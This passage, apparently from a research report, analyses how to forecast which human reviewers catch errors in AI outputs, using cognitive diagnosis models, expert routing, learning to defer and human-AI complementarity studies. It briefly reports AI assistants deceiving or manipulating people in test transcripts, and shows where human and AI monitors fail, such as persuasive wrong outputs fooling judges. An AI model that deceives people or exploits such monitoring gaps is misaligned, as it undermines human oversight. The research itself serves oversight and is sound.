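When the error is unknown, the forecaster again averages over the kinds of error found in similar past outputs. Suppose that in one type of report, half of the errors took only statistics to catch, 30% only code reading and 20% only domain knowledge. This reviewer would catch about 73% of them. In another type of report, where the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%, the reviewer would catch 50%.

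### When a habit of rejecting looks like skill

A habit of rejecting outputs distorts profiles as well as ability scores. Someone who rejects 20% of everything appears to guess correctly on 20% of the errors they don't understand. A reviewer who rejects everything catches all six planted errors, and the calculation above then gives a 97% probability that they have all three skills.

The test therefore needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones, on the same subjects. If reviewers without domain knowledge reject 40% of the correct outputs that call for it, g for errors that call for it should be about 0.4 instead of 0.2. If a reviewer is initially as likely as not to have domain knowledge, and catches two errors that need only that skill, the probability that they have it rises to 95% when g is 0.2, but only to 84% when g is 0.4.

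Correct outputs are much less useful than incorrect ones for finding out which skills a reviewer has. If skilled reviewers accept 95% of correct outputs and unskilled reviewers accept 80%, accepting one multiplies the odds that the reviewer has the skill by about 1.2. Catching an error multiplies those odds by 4.5 when g, the chance that an unskilled reviewer catches it, is 0.2.

Help from an AI tool can also make a reviewer look more skilled than they are. In *Beyond Response Scoring*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that AI had helped with each of a set of students' written mathematics answers, and gave suspicious answers less weight when inferring ten skills with G-DINA. On 49,402 graded answers, the weighting reduced their automatic grader's average error by 4.2%. An organisation can avoid most of this guesswork by recording when its reviewers use an AI tool.

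### Filling in the Q-matrix

Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026) argue in *Curriculum Brain* that schools rarely use cognitive diagnosis because someone has to work out which skills each question requires. This work is harder for AI outputs, because new ones arrive every day, while an exam has a fixed set of questions. Tamboli et al. propose mapping all the skills in a curriculum once, then matching questions to the map as needed. They have built maps for 223 textbook chapters but have not yet matched any questions to them or fitted a diagnosis model.

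Experts usually fill in the table, and they often disagree. In *Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, Du, Shen and Ma (2026) describe seven specialists who matched 20 English reading questions to eight skills. Their initial agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.569. Discussion raised it to 0.833, though the consensus could still be wrong. Experts may also forget skills they use without thinking, so researchers sometimes ask test-takers to describe how they reach their answers. Du and colleagues built a second table this way from the written accounts of 16 students.

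Wrong entries in the matrix distort the estimated slip and guess rates. Suppose an error needs statistics and domain knowledge, but the matrix lists only statistics. If half the reviewers who know statistics lack domain knowledge, the group catches 55% of such errors, and the model estimates a slip rate of 45% instead of 10%. If the matrix lists a skill that the error doesn't need, some reviewers the model classes as unskilled will catch the error easily, which raises the estimated guess rate. If all eight skill profiles are equally common, wrongly listing domain knowledge for an error that needs only statistics raises that estimate from 20% to 43%.

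Statistical methods look for such signs in the responses and suggest corrections. The corrected matrix can fit better but contain skills that nobody can interpret. These methods also need many test-takers. The two studies below that tested matrices against responses had about 600 and 1,083, while a review team may have 20 members.

Language models can draft a matrix in minutes, but the results vary. In *The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices*, Fan, Bialo and Li (2026) gave several models the training materials that human raters had used for a 20-question reading test. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with a previously validated matrix was 0.63, higher than that of any of the four human raters. The other models scored between 0.12 and 0.33. When the researchers repeated the test with newer models in January 2026, the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.42, below all four human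 raters. ChatGPT 5.2 assigned no vocabulary or grammar skills to any question because, it said, none depended on rare words or complex sentences. The researchers interpreted this as the model reinterpreting the coding rules. The validated matrix may also contain mistakes, and the models' answers can vary from run to run.

Du and colleagues compared matrices by how well each explained students' answers, which avoids treating any one matrix as correct. The best overall was a draft by the DeepSeek model that two of the experts then revised. Using this matrix, the diagnosis model placed an estimated 71% of students in the correct profile out of 256, compared with 57% using the experts' own matrix. Three unrevised AI drafts reached 67% to 71%. These accuracies are based on the diagnosis model's own probabilities, since nobody knew the students' true skills. The revision mattered because DeepSeek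 had listed unnecessary skills for five of the 20 questions, and had given one of those questions six skills in total.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, used misconceptions in place of skills, on a 26-question physics test. Given five questions annotated by five physics education researchers as examples, GPT-5 produced a matrix linking questions to misconceptions. This matrix predicted students' answers with an AUROC of 0.780, against 0.717 for the published expert matrix. Yet GPT-5's most confident labels matched only 41 of the experts' 76 links and added 52 others. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues caution that a better fit doesn't prove that the matrix describes how students think. A better fit may be enough for forecasting, but training reviewers in a missing skill requires the label to be right.

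### Telling every profile apart

Some sets of errors can't separate certain profiles, no matter how many people take the test. If every statistics error also requires code reading, a reviewer who knows only statistics will do exactly as badly as one with neither skill. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved which Q-matrices avoid such problems in DINA. Their theorem covers the usual case in which the analyst knows the matrix but has to estimate the slip rates, the guess rates and how common each profile is. The matrix must meet three conditions:

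- For each skill, at least one error requires that skill and nothing else.
- At least three errors require each skill.
- After setting aside one single-skill error for each skill, no two skills appear in exactly the same remaining errors.

The six planted errors meet all three conditions. Replacing the last three errors with ones that each need every skill would break the third condition, although each skill would still appear in four errors.

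Gu and Xu simulated a test of two skills whose answers could not determine the guess rates or the share of people in each skill profile. Two of its ten questions needed one skill each and the other eight needed both. With 100,000 simulated test-takers, guess rates of about 20% on both single-skill questions fitted the answers well. Rates of 32% and 5%, with slightly different shares of people in each profile, fitted exactly as well.

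The same conditions apply to DINO. They are also necessary for G-DINA, but may not be sufficient. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models* (2023) proves that they also hold for a version of DINA with graded scores instead of right and wrong. Learning the matrix itself from the responses requires at least K + ⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 questions for K skills, or six for three skills and 12 for eight, according to *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018).

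Errors in everyday work seldom follow this pattern, so an organisation will probably have to plant errors that each test a single skill. It will also need more than the minimum number of errors to diagnose individuals. Even if the analyst already knows that s is 0.1 and g is 0.2, and all profiles are equally common, the most likely profile after the six errors is the true one only 68% of the time. With 15 errors, five testing each skill alone, this rises to 90%.

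### Whether one ability is enough

Many psychometricians doubt that the extra detail is worth having. Von Davier and Haberman (2014), in *Hierarchical Diagnostic Classification Models Morphing into Unidimensional ‘Diagnostic’ Classification Models*, criticised a diagnosis model that Templin and Bradshaw had tried on an English proficiency exam. In their experience, simpler models regularly fit as well or better, and a model with a single ability fitted the exam data best. The exam's three skills allowed eight profiles, but four of these had few people or none, apparently because people learned the skills in a fixed order.

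*The Use and Misuse of Psychometric Models* (Templin and Bradshaw, 2013), a reply, accepts that result for this exam but not as a general rule. Exam makers commonly drop questions that don't fit a single ability, so the remaining questions make people look as if they differ in only one way. The reply cites a test of teachers' knowledge of fractions, designed from the start to measure several skills, as evidence that separate skills can be measured. It also argues that telling a student which two of three skills they have is more useful than telling them they have two.

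Good average accuracy can also hide the failures that a forecaster most wants to find. Suppose only a tenth of errors need domain knowledge, and the reviewer with the other two skills catches 20% of those and 90% of the rest. That reviewer catches 83% of all errors. A single score that predicts 83% every time is off by only seven percentage points for most errors, but by 63 points for the ones that need domain knowledge, which someone else should be looking for.

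Reviewers who check AI outputs may well lack different checking skills, since a programmer and a doctor learn different things, but no published study appears to have diagnosed those skills. The closest large test used language models as the test-takers. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 language models and predicted whether they would answer new questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.89. A statistical model with a single ability scored 0.5, but only because the researchers gave every new question the same difficulty, so it could not distinguish between questions. Some of the 35-ability version's advantage may therefore arise because questions requiring certain skills are harder for all language models.

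A fairer comparison would also give the single-ability model the Q-matrix, which Fischer's model can use by treating each skill as a feature that adds to an error's difficulty. An organisation could fit both models to the same verdicts and see which better predicts the results on new errors, counting each kind of error separately. If the profiles do no better, the single score is preferable, because it needs fewer verdicts and nobody has to decide which skills a reviewer either has or lacks.

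## Assigning scarce experts by forecast

The methods in the previous sections can estimate how likely an ordinary reviewer is to catch an error in a given output, and how likely an expert is. To decide who should review the output, an organisation also has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### What an expert adds

An expert prevents harm only if the output is wrong, the ordinary reviewer would have missed the error, and the expert catches it. The expected benefit is therefore the chance that the output is wrong, times the expert's gain in catch rate, times the harm from a missed error. Against this, the expert's time costs more, and the expert may reject more right outputs. Subtracting both costs gives

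value = p(E − R)M − (1 − p)(e − r)N − T

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong. E and R are the catch rates of the expert and the ordinary reviewer, and e and r are their false-rejection rates. M is the harm from a missed error, N is the cost of a false rejection, and T is the extra cost of the expert's time.

In three new invented cases, a missed error always does the same harm (M = 1), and the expert and the ordinary reviewer have the same false-rejection rate. The last two columns show the expected harm prevented, before subtracting the cost of anyone's time.

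| Output | Chance the AI is wrong | Reviewer's catch rate | Expert's catch rate | Reviewer instead of no review | Expert instead of reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | 95% | 0.27 | 0.015 |
| B | 5% | 20% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.03 | 0 |

As in the first section's example, the AI's uncertainty is a poor guide to where an expert helps. The expert helps twice as much on B as on A, although A is six times as likely to be wrong. Ranking the outputs by how poorly the ordinary reviewer checks them would also mislead, because it would put C first, where the expert adds nothing. A should go to the ordinary reviewer, who catches nearly all its errors, and B to the expert. For C, the organisation needs a better way to check the output, such as a test it can run, or it should avoid relying on the output. Tasks that no expert can check are the extreme case of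 C.

Costs can change these decisions. If a missed error costs $10,000 and the expert costs $200 more than the ordinary reviewer, sending B to the expert gains $100 on average and sending A loses $50. False rejections can matter even more. Suppose the expert rejects 5% of right outputs and the ordinary reviewer 2%, and a false rejection is as bad as a missed error. Before subtracting the expert's extra cost, the value of sending B falls from 0.03 to 0.0015, and the value of sending A falls below zero. B's value falls so far because 95% of outputs like B are right, and the expert wrongly rejects an extra 3% of those.

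The formula assumes that the expert replaces the ordinary reviewer. If the expert instead checks outputs that the reviewer has accepted, the benefit depends on how many of the reviewer's misses the expert would catch, which can't be calculated from their separate catch rates. On C, two people who each catch 10% of errors would together catch 20% if they never caught the same ones, and 10% if they always did.

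### A fixed budget and a reserve for audits

Most organisations have a fixed number of expert hours, so they should rank outputs by the expected harm that an hour of review prevents and work down the list until the hours run out. If an output like A takes the expert one hour and one like B takes three, spending three hours on outputs like A prevents 0.045 of expected harm, while spending them on a single output like B prevents 0.03. Organisations can use the harm prevented by the last hour to judge whether another expert would be worth the cost.

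Raghu and colleagues generalise the problem by letting the planner choose how much human effort each case gets, including none. The planner tries to minimise the AI's errors on the cases people skip plus the human errors on the rest, within the total effort available. If each extra hour on a case reduces errors less than the one before, the planner can assign hours one at a time, always to the case where the next hour reduces errors most.

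Experts who see only the outputs a forecast selects can't discover where the forecast is wrong. If it classes a whole category of output as safe, experts never see the errors in that category, and their verdicts can't be used to correct the next version. An organisation can avoid this by reserving some expert hours, perhaps a tenth, for random audits of the outputs the forecast didn't select.

If 200 random audits find no missed errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of those outputs contain an error the expert would have caught. That is enough to expose a badly wrong forecast. But if 1% of the outputs contain such an error, 200 audits will find about two, which is too few to estimate a separate catch rate for each kind of error. The organisation would still need planted errors for that. Audits also can't reveal errors that the experts themselves miss.

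### Forecasting doctors' mistakes

The study of eye photographs described in the first section shows how a planner might obtain such forecasts. Raghu and colleagues gave each photograph a triage score, the predicted human error minus the predicted AI error. The AI took the photographs with the highest scores and the doctors took the rest. Two small neural networks made the predictions from each photograph's embedding. One predicted whether doctors would disagree with one another, as a stand-in for human error. The other predicted whether the AI's grade would differ from the doctors' grades.

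When the researchers ranked the photographs by this score, the AI made no errors on the first 44%, compared with 35% when they ranked them by the AI's uncertainty alone. They used the answer key to find where the errors began, so a cut-off fixed in advance might let a few errors through on new photographs. Ranking by the actual error rates instead of the predicted ones did much better still, so more accurate forecasts would have helped.

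It also helps to forecast human disagreement directly. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of finding patients whose doctors would disagree. The first was to train a classifier to predict the doctors' grades and measure uncertainty by the spread of its predictions. The second was to train a model on the disagreement itself. The model trained on disagreement had a higher AUROC, at 0.781 against 0.766 for predicting disagreement, and 0.748 against 0.706 when the measure of disagreement gave more weight to large differences.

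The researchers proved that the classifier method is biased when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two groups of patients have similar photographs but different medical histories. Every doctor diagnoses the disease in the first group, and no doctor does in the second. A classifier given only the photographs assigns each patient a 50% chance of a diagnosis, which looks like maximum uncertainty, although the doctors never disagree. A model trained to predict disagreement would predict none.

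Disagreement is an imperfect measure of error because doctors can all make the same mistake. The researchers therefore also tested the models on a small set of photographs for which several doctors had agreed on a diagnosis after discussion. The models trained on disagreement were again better at identifying cases where an individual doctor's grade differed from the agreed one. An organisation that has past verdicts should likewise train its forecast on reviewers' mistakes instead of inferring them from the AI's uncertainty.

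### Learning to defer

Computer scientists study a closely related problem called learning to defer, in which a model is trained both to answer questions and to choose which ones to leave to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all mistakes are equally bad and the expert's time is not counted. The model should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If the expert's time is counted, the model should defer less often.

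The formula for the value of an expert gives the same rule, with the ordinary reviewer in place of the model. If M and N are both 1 and T is zero, the value is the expert's chance of a correct verdict minus the ordinary reviewer's.

Mozannar and Sontag's training method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For an example whose right answer is y, the model tries to minimise

loss = −log P(y) − m × log P(defer)

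where m is 1 if the expert answered that example correctly and 0 otherwise. The model therefore earns credit for deferring only on examples that the expert got right. In an ideally trained model, the probability of "defer" is a / (1 + a), where a is the expert's chance of being right on such a case. The probability of each ordinary answer is its chance of being right divided by the same 1 + a. If the expert is right 80% of the time and the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right, "defer" gets 0.44 and the best answer 0.39, so the model defers. A system trained this way thus makes its own forecast of the expert's accuracy on each item.

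Mozannar and Sontag also show why it can be a mistake to train the model first and add the deferral rule afterwards. In their example, the larger of two groups of cases is too complicated for a simple model, but the expert is always right on it. The model could handle the smaller group, but if it is trained on all the cases, it does badly on both groups. Training it together with the deferral rule allows it to fit the smaller group well, while the larger group goes to the expert. This would matter to an organisation that trains its own automated checker to work alongside experts, but it matters less to one that buys a finished AI system and can train only the router.

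### Where the AI's confidence was enough

Three studies have tested routing on tasks closer to AI oversight, but none involved experts. Their routers chose between an AI's answer and the answers of lay raters hired through Prolific, a recruitment site.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI fact-checker and people judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people.

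The router kept the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 62%. For the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, it used the people's verdict. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The router had no estimate of how hard each sentence was for people. It worked because the AI's accuracy fell sharply with its confidence, while human accuracy fell less.

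The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which inflates the result a little. When they later collected new human ratings of those sentences and kept the threshold, the combination reached 90.3%. The gain was therefore unlikely to be a fluke of the first ratings, though the test included no new sentences.

Jain and colleagues also tried nine kinds of AI assistance on the sentences the AI was least sure about. Showing people just the search results and quotations the AI had selected was the only kind that clearly raised their accuracy. It helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had misjudged.

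With evidence from the AI, the combination reached 91.3%, two points above the first result. Part of that gain may come from practice, because the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round. Individual raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. An organisation therefore has to keep measuring its reviewers' catch rates, with and without assistance, as they gain experience.

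### Where it was not

The gain nearly disappeared on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with 420 people in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long documents and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. They left one source out of the routing test because the AI got almost everything right. On the remaining 952 items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of three people was right 49.9% of the time. The best router was right 69.3% of the time.

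A gain of 0.4 percentage points on 952 items is about four more correct answers, and the researchers estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. Routing also had less room to improve accuracy, because people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items. The routers left at least 93% of the answers to the AI.

The AI's confidence was least useful on the three sets of deception transcripts. The researchers tried 39 ways of calculating it, and none predicted the AI's mistakes better than chance. Yet people and the AI often made different mistakes on these transcripts. In one set, people noticed an assistant manoeuvring someone into giving away an email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links and code. A router that could classify the kind of threat in each transcript might have used both strengths.

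### The largest test

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with more room for improvement. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight sources. The raters judged, for example, whether an AI had lied, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and whether claims about different cultures were true. The plurality answer of three unassisted raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time.

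| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either the human or the AI has it, would score 78.0%. If human and AI mistakes had been unrelated, people would have been right and the AI wrong on 21.7% of the items, and the perfect router would have reached 87%. The possible gain was therefore nine points smaller because people and the AI tended to fail on the same items.

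People still complemented the AI better than another AI did. On the test items, a perfect router would have scored 74.9% choosing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and 78% to 79% choosing between the people and either one of those models. The people were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight sources. An organisation deciding who reviews an output should therefore compare reviewers by the share of the AI's actual errors they catch, not by their overall accuracy.

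None of the routers came close to the perfect score. A router's choice matters only on the 28.2% of items where either the person or the AI is right, but not both. It has to choose correctly on 55% of those items to equal the AI alone, and on 73% to gain five points. The researchers tested 260 configurations, each combining a data source, a confidence measure, a calibration method, and a pairing of people with a model. For each configuration, they tried several routing policies and kept the one that did best on the test items. Even with that advantage, the routers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people or the model alone.

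Some small gains don't show up in the average. With all the sources combined, routing between Sonnet and unassisted people scored about 0.9 points higher than Sonnet alone, mostly because of the factual and cultural questions. The safety tasks were harder. The study compared a router based on the consistency of the answers with two versions of a router based on written rules. On three sources that involve deception or unsafe actions, all three routers missed the same 59% of the available human corrections. On the other five sources, they all missed the same correction only about 3% or 4% of the time.

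With assistance, people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, so the router could gain less by sending items to them. One kind of assistance showed people Sonnet's three likeliest answers in random order, with a reason for each. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They were right where Sonnet was wrong on only about 7% of all items, so a perfect router would have reached roughly 72% accuracy, compared with 78% without assistance. In the other kind, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on Gemini's mistakes fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

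These percentages are close to catch rates, but on many tasks people answered the question themselves instead of accepting or rejecting an answer they were shown. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, where the right response was to refuse, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first form of assistance and to 84.9% with the second. The conditions came from separate studies without confirmed random assignment, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the decline. But Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, and Schlicker and colleagues found it among doctors.

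### Calibration and discrimination

Both of the less successful studies calibrated the AI's confidence before using it. A forecast is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the outputs to which it gives a 30% chance of error are wrong. A calibrated forecast may still be poor at separating wrong outputs from correct ones. AUROC measures this ability, called discrimination.

The difference is clearest in a hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs, 300 of them wrong, from which an organisation can send 100 to experts. One forecast gives every output the same chance of error. A second splits the batch into halves with 50 and 250 errors. A third makes the same split but overstates the risk.

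| Forecast chance of error | Calibrated? | AUROC | Wrong outputs among the 100 sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for all | Yes | 0.50 | 30 |
| 10% or 50% | Yes | 0.74 | 50 |
| 60% or 90% | No | 0.74 | 50 |

The first forecast is perfectly calibrated but finds no more errors than choosing at random. The third has badly wrong probabilities but finds as many errors as the second. The usual calibration methods change the scores but keep them in essentially the same order, so they can turn the third forecast into the second but can't help the first find more errors. On the deception transcripts, Xu and colleagues had a forecast like the first, with an AUROC of about 0.5 however they calibrated it.

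Shi and colleagues found somewhat better discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among the human raters. After adjustment, the average gap between the models' stated confidence and actual accuracy was only 4 to 9 percentage points across all sources together, but 14 to 18 points within a single source, because overconfidence on some tasks cancelled out underconfidence on others when the sources were combined. The larger gap applies to a router that handles one kind of work.

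Predicting the AI's mistakes with a high AUROC still wouldn't be enough, because people may fail on the same items, as on output C. On cultural questions where Sonnet's five attempts disagreed and either people or Sonnet was right, but not both, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. On reasoning puzzles that met the same condition, people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times. The router therefore has to distinguish items where people would correct the AI from items where they would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

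An organisation needs roughly calibrated probabilities to decide whether a review is worth $200, or to multiply the chance of error by a gain in catch rate that varies between outputs. If review hours are fixed and the catch rate is the same on every output, ranking outputs by their chance of error is enough.

A judge's confidence is a much better guide to which cases it should pass on when the second judge is nearly always at least as good as the first. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a cheap AI judge called JEV that passes its uncertain cases to OpenAI's GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV passed 31% of cases to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the price. When JEV was at least 90% confident, the two judges were almost equally accurate, so accepting JEV's verdict sacrificed little accuracy.

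Routing from ordinary reviewers to experts may be closer to this case than to the contest between lay raters and an AI, if the experts are better at checking the outputs they receive. But JEV's confidence predicted its errors less well where polished writing misled it, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the two answers had the same style. Human reviewers who feel sure about a persuasive wrong output would cause the same problem.

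Li and colleagues also measured how much local data a router needs. When they set the threshold to the value that looked best on about 100 labelled cases, the router had roughly a 45% risk of being more than two points less accurate than GPT-6. Using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy to set the threshold cut that risk to about 5%. Random expert audits could supply the labels for setting a threshold in human review.

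### Routers that learned who was right

Shi and colleagues also trained routers on records of which answers had been right. The simplest router used both sides' confidence in two regressions, one to predict whether the AI was right and one to predict whether the people were. When confidence was measured by how consistent the answers were, the router for Gemini always chose the AI, so it missed all 418 chances for people to correct the AI. The router for Sonnet chose the people on 83 more questions than a simple comparison of confidence did. On those questions, it corrected 17 of the AI's errors and introduced 16 new ones.

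These regressions also can't choose until people have answered, because they use people's confidence or level of agreement. They could improve accuracy, but they can't save any human time. An organisation with few experts needs a forecast it can make before an expert reviews the output.

One of the trained routers did make such a forecast. It used the internal state of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, after it had processed a question but before it answered. The router was trained on 794 questions to predict how much better or worse the people would do than the model. It beat both the people and the model on two of the eight sources, reasoning puzzles and lie detection. On the reasoning puzzles, it was right on 44.1% of items, compared with 40.3% for the model and 39.9% for the people. A perfect router would have reached 56.7%.

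Over all the sources, the method sent 95.8% of questions to people and gave only 13 more right answers, out of more than 3,000, than always choosing people. Its gain on the reasoning set came from distinguishing between types of question. It sent every pronoun question to people and most truth-teller puzzles to the model, but within any one type it did no better than always choosing whichever was stronger, people or the model.

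Written rules did no better. Xu and colleagues had noticed patterns such as people's skill at spotting social manipulation. Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which then assigned each question to a person or to the AI. Averaged over the eight sources, the two versions of the instructions scored 1.1 and 1.2 points below the AI alone, a difference that chance could explain. The instructions gained about five points on lie detection and lost about seven on cultural questions. Adding examples to them changed the assignment of 20 of 54 logic puzzles, because the model sometimes classed a puzzle as careful routine work, which the rules assigned to people, and sometimes as formal reasoning, which they assigned to the AI.

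In a separate analysis, the researchers trained a model to predict only whether people would answer correctly. Its AUROC within each source averaged 0.61, compared with 0.73 for a similar model that predicted the AI's mistakes. The low figure fits the earlier evidence that difficulty for people is harder to predict from text than difficulty for AI. The researchers did not test a router that used the model of human accuracy.

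### Which routers forecast human error

Most of these tests therefore provide little evidence about the allocation formula, which requires an estimate of how likely people are to fail on each item.

| Test | What the router used | Forecast of human error on each item? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | Predicted errors of doctors and AI | Yes, through predicted disagreement | Better than using the AI's uncertainty alone |
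| Fact-checking | AI's confidence | No | 1.6 points above the AI |
| Eight mixed sources | AI's confidence, sometimes with people's own | No | 0.4 points above the AI |
| Eight safety-related sources | Confidence of AI and people | No; people's confidence came after they answered | On average, 0.3 points below the better source |
| Same sources, written rules | Type of question | Only by type | About 1 point below the AI, within chance |
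| Same sources, trained router | The question, as represented inside a model | Yes, combined with the AI's error | Better than both sides on two of eight sources |

The two routers that did forecast human error for each item got different results. The doctors answered the same question about every photograph, and the researchers had a large set of photographs that doctors had graded. The router for safety-related tasks learned from 794 questions of very different kinds. An organisation that reviews one kind of output and keeps its past verdicts would be closer to the doctors' situation, though neither test shows how many verdicts it would need.

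Neither router estimated separate catch rates for an ordinary reviewer and an expert, or used a reviewer's measured ability or skill profile. A direct test would allocate the same number of expert hours by each of several rules, such as random choice, the AI's uncertainty and the full formula, and compare the missed errors and false rejections on new outputs. No published study appears to have done this.

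## Where the assumptions about skill fail on superhuman tasks

Sending hard outputs to an expert helps only if some expert can judge them, and on a superhuman task none can do so reliably. The forecasts also become less reliable, because they depend on four assumptions about skill that can fail on such a task: that someone can list the skills the task requires, that some reviewers have each of those skills, that more skill means fewer failures, and that difficulty doesn't change when the AI does. These assumptions can fail in ordinary work too, but there a specialist can usually find out why.

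### Skills that nobody can name

A Q-matrix has one column for each skill, and someone has to choose the columns before a diagnosis model can use them. In the earlier example of AI-written medical analyses, the columns were statistics, code reading and domain knowledge. A specialist can identify these skills by following the analysis and seeing where it could go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some future AI research will rely on unfamiliar concepts, or on rules of thumb that an AI has picked up from patterns in vast amounts of data, and that people may be unable to follow it. Reviewers may then realize they are lost but be unable to tell which skill would help them.

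An AI could label the skills in its own reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026) had four language models solve fraction problems step by step and name the skill that each step used. They built matrices from these labels, recording which skills each problem requires. On 11 problems, these matrices had an average overlap of 0.809 with the experts' matrix. Matrices that the models wrote directly, without the steps, had a higher overlap, 0.877, and varied less from run to run. But with labelled steps, a person who disagrees with an entry can look up the step that produced it.

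That advantage shrinks on a superhuman task, because the person has to understand the step. The steps a model writes down may also differ from the ones that led to its answer. The models in this study chose from four skills that experts had defined, for a type of problem that schools teach. The method can help match errors to known skills, but the study doesn't show that it can discover unknown ones.

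The main fix is to infer which skills each error requires from the pattern of verdicts. Suppose, ignoring slips and guesses, that 60% of reviewers catch error 1, 50% catch error 2, and 30% catch both, and that exactly those who catch both also catch error 3. If error 3 needed only the skill behind error 1, 60% would catch it. A matrix in which error 3 needs both skills fits the verdicts exactly.

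*Theory of self-learning Q-matrix* (Liu, Xu and Ying, 2010) turned this reasoning into a general method for DINA, the diagnosis model in which a reviewer needs every listed skill. For each possible matrix, the analyst finds the mix of skill profiles that comes closest to reproducing the share of people who caught each error and each combination of errors, then chooses the matrix with the smallest mismatch. If enough people take the test, this finds the true matrix under certain conditions, one of which is that every skill profile occurs in the population.

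The resulting columns have no names. An organisation would learn that its reviewers differ in two ways, and which errors depend on each, but someone would still have to read the errors to guess what the two skills are. The organisation doesn't need to identify the skills to forecast errors, but it does to hire and train reviewers.

*A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) applied the idea to Boost Reading, a reading programme for which no experts had matched items to skills. With three skills, each item can require any of seven combinations, so even 20 items allow about 80 quadrillion matrices. The researchers therefore sampled matrices instead of trying them all. They kept only those in which at least three items required each skill, to avoid matrices that they could not estimate from the data. With this rule, the analysis could not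 have revealed a skill that only one or two items needed.

All such methods need reviewers to give different verdicts. Liu and colleagues point out that if everyone has every skill, everyone answers everything correctly, whatever the matrix. Verdicts are just as uninformative when everyone gets everything wrong. So verdicts may be least informative about the skills needed to review an output when those skills are hardest to name. An organisation could create more variation by recruiting reviewers from several fields, giving them different tools, or adding simpler versions of the same task that some of them get right.

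### Skills that nobody has

Sometimes an analyst can name the skill but no reviewer has it. DINA's formula shows what the data can still reveal. Let r be 1 if a reviewer catches an error and 0 if they miss it, and let ξ be 1 if they have every skill it requires and 0 otherwise. With slip rate s and guess rate g, the probability of the verdict is

P(r) = [(1 − s)^r × s^(1 − r)]^ξ × [g^r × (1 − g)^(1 − r)]^(1 − ξ)

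If nobody has one of the required skills, ξ is 0 for everyone. The first bracket, raised to the power of zero, equals 1 and drops out. Multiplying the probabilities for n reviewers, x of whom caught the error, gives

likelihood = g^x × (1 − g)^(n − x)

If 4 out of 20 reviewers catch the error, the best estimate of g is 20%, but the slip rate can't be estimated because 5% fits exactly as well as 75%.

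This does little harm to a forecast for the same 20 people, who each have about a 20% chance of catching another error like it. But the organisation can't tell whether to look for someone with the missing skill, who would catch 95% of such errors if s is 5% but only 25% if s is 75%.

The data also can't show which skill is missing. Suppose an AI's proof about encryption contains an error. Half of the reviewers know statistics, but none knows number theory or quantum algorithms, so their results can't show which of those two would help them find the error.

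| Skills the error might require | Reviewers with all of them | Catch rate DINA predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | None | g for everyone |
| Quantum algorithms | None | g for everyone |
| Number theory and quantum algorithms | None | g for everyone |
| Number theory and statistics | None | g for everyone |
| Statistics | Half | 1 − s for statisticians, g for the rest |

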